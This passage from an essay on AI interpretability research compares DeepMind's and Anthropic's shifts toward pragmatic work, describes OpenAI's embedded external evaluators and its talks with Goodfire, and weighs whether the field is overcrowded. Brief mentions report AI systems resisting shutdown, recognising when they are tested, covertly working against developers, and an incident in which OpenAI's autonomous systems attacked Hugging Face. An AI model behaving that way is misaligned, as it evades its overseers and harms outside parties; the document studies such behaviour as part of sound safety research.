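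Lindsey presents decomposition as what the team historically did most, but does not say that it failed. Researchers at Anthropic were still publishing work of this kind in August. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the "ambitious hope" of reading a network as people read a computer program, and explain why finding good components would not be enough. Features interact through a residual stream with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so even a perfect list of features would have connections that do nothing or do harm. For example, two features can be strongly connected but never active together. Anthropic had seen many such unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku but had not shown that they were interference, so Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer in which they could measure what each connection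 did.

The Jacobian lens seems closer to the newer directions, because researchers can use it to read out a concept without first tracing every component that produced it. The version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in October still applies a single linear calculation at each layer, so users of the old lens can switch to it easily. An investigator can use the reading within an afternoon, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the concept.

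### Two laboratories, similar decisions

The announcements came a year and two days apart, and both teams moved away from complete explanation as their main goal. Their reasons were less alike:

| | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main reasons | Disappointing progress on ambitious work, and richer behaviour to study | Less legible reasoning, and real incidents to investigate |
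| When work should pay off | Within about 10 years, with special value on the next 2 to 5 | Immediately or within 6 to 18 months |
| Basic science | Sceptical unless it has clear milestones | Continues on cognition and generalisation |
| Reading a model's written reasoning | One of the first methods to try | Likely to catch less as models improve |

The last row shows the most important difference. Google DeepMind's team had been impressed by how much it could learn without activations, as in its shutdown study. Lindsey argues that researchers can learn less this way than they used to. A year of AI progress could explain the change, so the teams don't necessarily disagree about what was sensible in 2025. But Anthropic's reasons provide more support for work on model internals.

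Sceptics may read the two decisions as an admission of defeat. One long-standing critic, commenting on Google DeepMind's essay, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people change direction quietly. That reading fits Anthropic less well, because Lindsey says that safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Neither team has stopped studying models' internals. Lindsey's post is too recent to have drawn the kind of public argument that followed the DeepMind essay.

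The agreement between the two teams would be stronger evidence if they had reached it independently. They had seen many of the same disappointing results, and they follow each other's work closely. The main example in the DeepMind essay is an experiment by Lindsey's group, and Lindsey helped the DeepMind team compare his approach with theirs. Both teams also work for companies that release frontier models, so they have urgent questions to answer before each release and access that most researchers lack. An academic with a small open model and five years of funding has neither those deadlines nor that access.

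The decisions do show that two groups with long experience of ambitious work, and strong reasons to want it to succeed, now think most of their time is better spent on other work. Their judgement about the next few years at a large AI company deserves to be taken seriously. It is much weaker evidence about whether complete explanations are possible, since neither team claims to have shown that they aren't.

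Other groups are still investing in them. In an essay published less than two months before Lindsey's post, Cammarata argues that the outlook for understanding whole networks may be far better than he had feared. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire, Cammarata's employer, about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This interest suggests that the leading laboratories haven't all reached the same view, though it isn't evidence that Cammarata is right. And if Google DeepMind's case for grounded work rests partly on how many people already do open-ended work, that case gets weaker each time another large team switches to grounded work.

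## Who does the work and how many people it should have

Google DeepMind's argument about where one more researcher would do the most good depends partly on the researcher's institution. Someone at an AI company may study a model months before its release. A doctoral student usually has to wait for a developer to publish a model's weights, but may be able to spend years on one question.

### What different organisations can do

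Frontier laboratories have unreleased models, records of how they trained them, and far more computing power than almost anyone else. The records matter because a finished model doesn't show what its training rewarded. Nanda and colleagues searched transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, for signs that it recognised when it was being tested, and found some. This was a first step towards learning whether reinforcement learning causes evaluation awareness. Outsiders could not have done this search because they had access only to the finished model, not the training transcripts.

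Even laboratories lack internal access to their competitors' models, so Nanda's team could not investigate shutdown resistance in OpenAI's Codex models.

University researchers have no release date to meet and can criticise any company, but they depend on what developers publish. Some questions require open training data as well as open weights. Data attribution, for example, traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Academics can do this work on OLMo because its developers released the training data too. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual overview of the field, lists only academic groups as funders of data attribution.

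Non-profits such as ARC can work on problems that are unlikely to lead to a product or a quick paper. Start-ups such as Goodfire can raise money for larger experiments, but their investors will eventually expect income.

People also move between these groups or belong to several. Barez and colleagues, who wrote the survey, come from universities, non-profits and start-ups, and one of them works at both MIT and Anthropic. Nanda told Wiblin that he takes on about eight people every six months through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. The entity-recognition latents, the hybrid reasoning model and CAFT all came from MATS projects that his team supervised. So people who were new to the field, with advice from inside a frontier laboratory, produced a good deal of DeepMind's evidence for its approach.

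### What shared tools make possible

Interpretability is cheap by the standards of AI research. Nanda points out that researchers don't have to train a language model, and that they can train an expensive tool such as a sparse autoencoder once and then reuse it cheaply.

Shared tools often let outsiders skip the expensive step. Gemma Scope provides trained autoencoders, so they don't have to train their own. On Neuronpedia, a public website, they can look up a latent, read the passages that activate it and try steering with it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project, runs large open-weight models on its own computers. Researchers can send it experiments that read or change activations in models too large for their own machines.

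These tools don't let outsiders study the internals of closed models. A dictionary for Gemma describes only Gemma, so someone still has to check whether a finding holds for Gemini or Claude. Outsiders also can't investigate most incidents inside a company, because they would need the transcripts and the exact version of the model involved.

Nanda expects computing power to become the main constraint on research as AI makes thinking and programming easier. That shift should favour interpretability over fields that need to train large models, but it may not help outsiders catch up with the AI labs, which can run many more experiments at once.

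### Outsiders inside OpenAI

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo Research gives the example of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a final version could not have caught it.

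In September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups:

| Group | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
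| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to help monitor and debug training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Depending on the project, assessors can see intermediate versions of models, source code and training data, which researchers working with open weights usually lack.

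The assessors still have much less access than employees. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee contacts Apollo Research's team without advance approval, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers conversations with employees important because they can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

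Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms on which Apollo Research can publish its findings. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's promise.

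The right to disclose a refusal at least lets readers learn where the evidence is incomplete. But an assessor who needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whereas a university researcher studying open weights doesn't need permission.

### The talks with Goodfire

Goodfire's role differs from an ordinary auditor's because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

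OpenAI had considered a much larger step, buying Goodfire, in the acquisition talks mentioned earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Altman and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. The talks took place during the summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire declined the offer because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

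The talks are good evidence that a company facing real incidents wanted more interpretability expertise, but much weaker evidence that Goodfire's methods work. A buyer may also want to hire talented staff, benefit from what they might discover later, or keep them away from a competitor. The sale would also have moved a major outside group into a frontier laboratory. Even without the sale, Goodfire is now examining OpenAI's models with financial backing from Anthropic, so it is independent in a different way from a university.

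### Whether outsiders should copy the laboratories

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that its approach is broadly applicable outside AI companies. Its best argument is that simple methods need less computing power and engineering, so trying them first should help outsiders even more than it helps the companies. Nanda told Wiblin that anyone could do research like the shutdown study with a good open-weight reasoning model. His team also denies that it chose this approach to prove its worth to Google, and points out that people outside the companies, including Stephen Casper and the academic Jacob Steinhardt, had argued for something similar.

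The opposing view is that universities should take on the slow, risky research that companies drop. Two large teams have now put near-term work first, which leaves fewer people on questions that take longer to answer. Companies will probably keep studying urgent problems in their own models whatever academics do, and they have better access to those models. An academic who studies evaluation awareness in an open model may spend a year repeating, in a less realistic setting, something a company already knows.

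DeepMind's reasoning supports part of this view. The team tells researchers to choose problems by comparative advantage, and it considers which projects it is better placed to do than outsiders when choosing its own. Outsiders who follow the same rule should therefore often choose different projects. The team also accepts that foundational science looks more reasonable to someone who expects AGI to be very different from language models. It suggests that such a person study topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition.

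DeepMind's team is more willing to relax its time limits on exploration for groups with early access to new frontier models, which few academics have. This nearly reverses the traditional arrangement, in which university researchers follow their curiosity and company researchers work to deadlines.

Academics may have less freedom to make long bets than proponents of those bets assume. Doctoral students need publications, and five years of funding can turn into a series of short projects. Some long bets are also too expensive for academics. ARC's tiny networks suit a university well, but weight-sparse transformers need far more computation than ordinary ones. Researchers outside DeepMind have good reason to copy its habit of making predictions that can fail, but less reason to copy its list of problems.

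### Two research communities

Interpretability researchers also differ in where they learned the subject. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense covers work that makes causal claims, and the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the word for a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety, or for interpretability as a whole. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a divide between that community and the researchers who were already studying language models' internals in academic natural language processing.

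Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, say that these once scattered communities have increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". They also show that much of the work draws on or resembles older research. Sparse autoencoders build on decades of research into sparse coding, and recent work on circuits in language models resembles 1990s research that extracted simple rule-following machines from recurrent neural networks. Newcomers who read only one community's papers may repeat work the other has already done.

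The divide also makes the field's researchers hard to count. An academic who probes language models for grammar may never describe the work as mechanistic or as AI safety, so a count of safety researchers will probably leave that person out.

### Whether interpretability has too many people

Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that interpretability probably attracts too large a share of the people entering AI safety. He called it "a bit of a nerd snipe", a puzzle so appealing that technical people work on it even if other work is more important. Interpretability also has better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control. Segerie and Hendrycks are more critical of the field's results, but Nanda's worry applies even if the research is good.

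People who complain about overcrowding may mean that interpretability has too many researchers, that it has enough researchers but they choose the wrong projects, or that newcomers join because they like the subject when another area needs them more. Each complaint requires different evidence and a different remedy.

For the first, Arb Research provides some rough estimates from December 2025, in full-time equivalents:

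| Area | Estimated researchers | Outputs listed for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 50–100 | 44 |
| Data attribution | 30–60 | 12 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Other interpretability | 30–60 | 19 |
| Extracting hidden knowledge | 20–40 | 9 |
| Lie and deception detectors | 10–50 | 11 |
| Comparing versions of a model | 10–30 | 9 |
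| Causal abstraction | 10–30 | 3 |

Adding up these rows would count many people more than once. For example, Arb Research names Leo Gao under both reverse engineering and sparse coding. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

The table shows far more reverse engineering than pragmatic work, and much of that difference comes from the labels. Lie detectors have their own row, although they are pragmatic by DeepMind's definition. The review's reverse engineering entry includes a paper on building AI agents to audit models for alignment. The entries for pragmatic and "other" interpretability have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30–60, so that estimate may not be a separate count of pragmatic work.

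Whether these numbers are too high depends on what other areas need. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs, and that 10 to 50 work on unlearning. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, so companies could hire for neglected areas instead of moving people out of interpretability. Money would be another useful measure, but the review gives no amount for sparse coding and describes its funders as "everyone, roughly".

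The complaint about projects has somewhat better support. Nanda and colleagues see a surplus of basic science, which they attribute to many researchers finding it the most appealing kind of work. Nanda also told Wiblin that some people were still taking apart small algorithmic tasks, which he thought was no longer very productive. But members of his team disagree about how much basic science the field should do, and the team is unsure whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

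If the projects are the problem, researchers may be able to switch to different ones without leaving the field. DeepMind's team argues that its members' skills transfer well. Someone who can design a patching experiment that rules out other explanations can use much the same reasoning to edit a prompt and find out why a model misbehaved. This is a good reason to think people can move from reverse engineering to auditing or monitoring, but it also weakens the case for staying in the field, because the same skills could help in other areas of safety.

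Nanda thinks people are less interchangeable than this suggests. He believes he would be much less effective in another field, partly because the quick feedback from interpretability experiments motivates him. He advises people who are indifferent between areas to choose a more neglected one, but he wants more talented people in every area of safety, including his own. A mistaken idea of the work may also attract some newcomers. He meets mathematically minded people who think they need a maths degree first, when they mostly need to be fluent in linear algebra and basic probability.

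Which field a researcher should choose can depend on their own strengths. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one more researcher contributes 10 points a year in AI control and 7 in interpretability. Someone equally good at both should choose control, but someone half as effective at control would contribute only 5 points there, compared with 7 in interpretability, and should choose interpretability.

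A field's appeal can also bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on safety. Suppose interpretability attracts 100 people, who contribute an average of 7 points each to safety, or 700 in total. If the field didn't exist, 40 of them might have gone into control and contributed an average of 10 points each, while the rest took ordinary software jobs and contributed nothing to safety. The total would then be only 400. With these numbers, interpretability's appeal does harm only if more than 70 of the 100 would otherwise have gone into control. Nobody knows the real share, and we can't work it out from headcounts.
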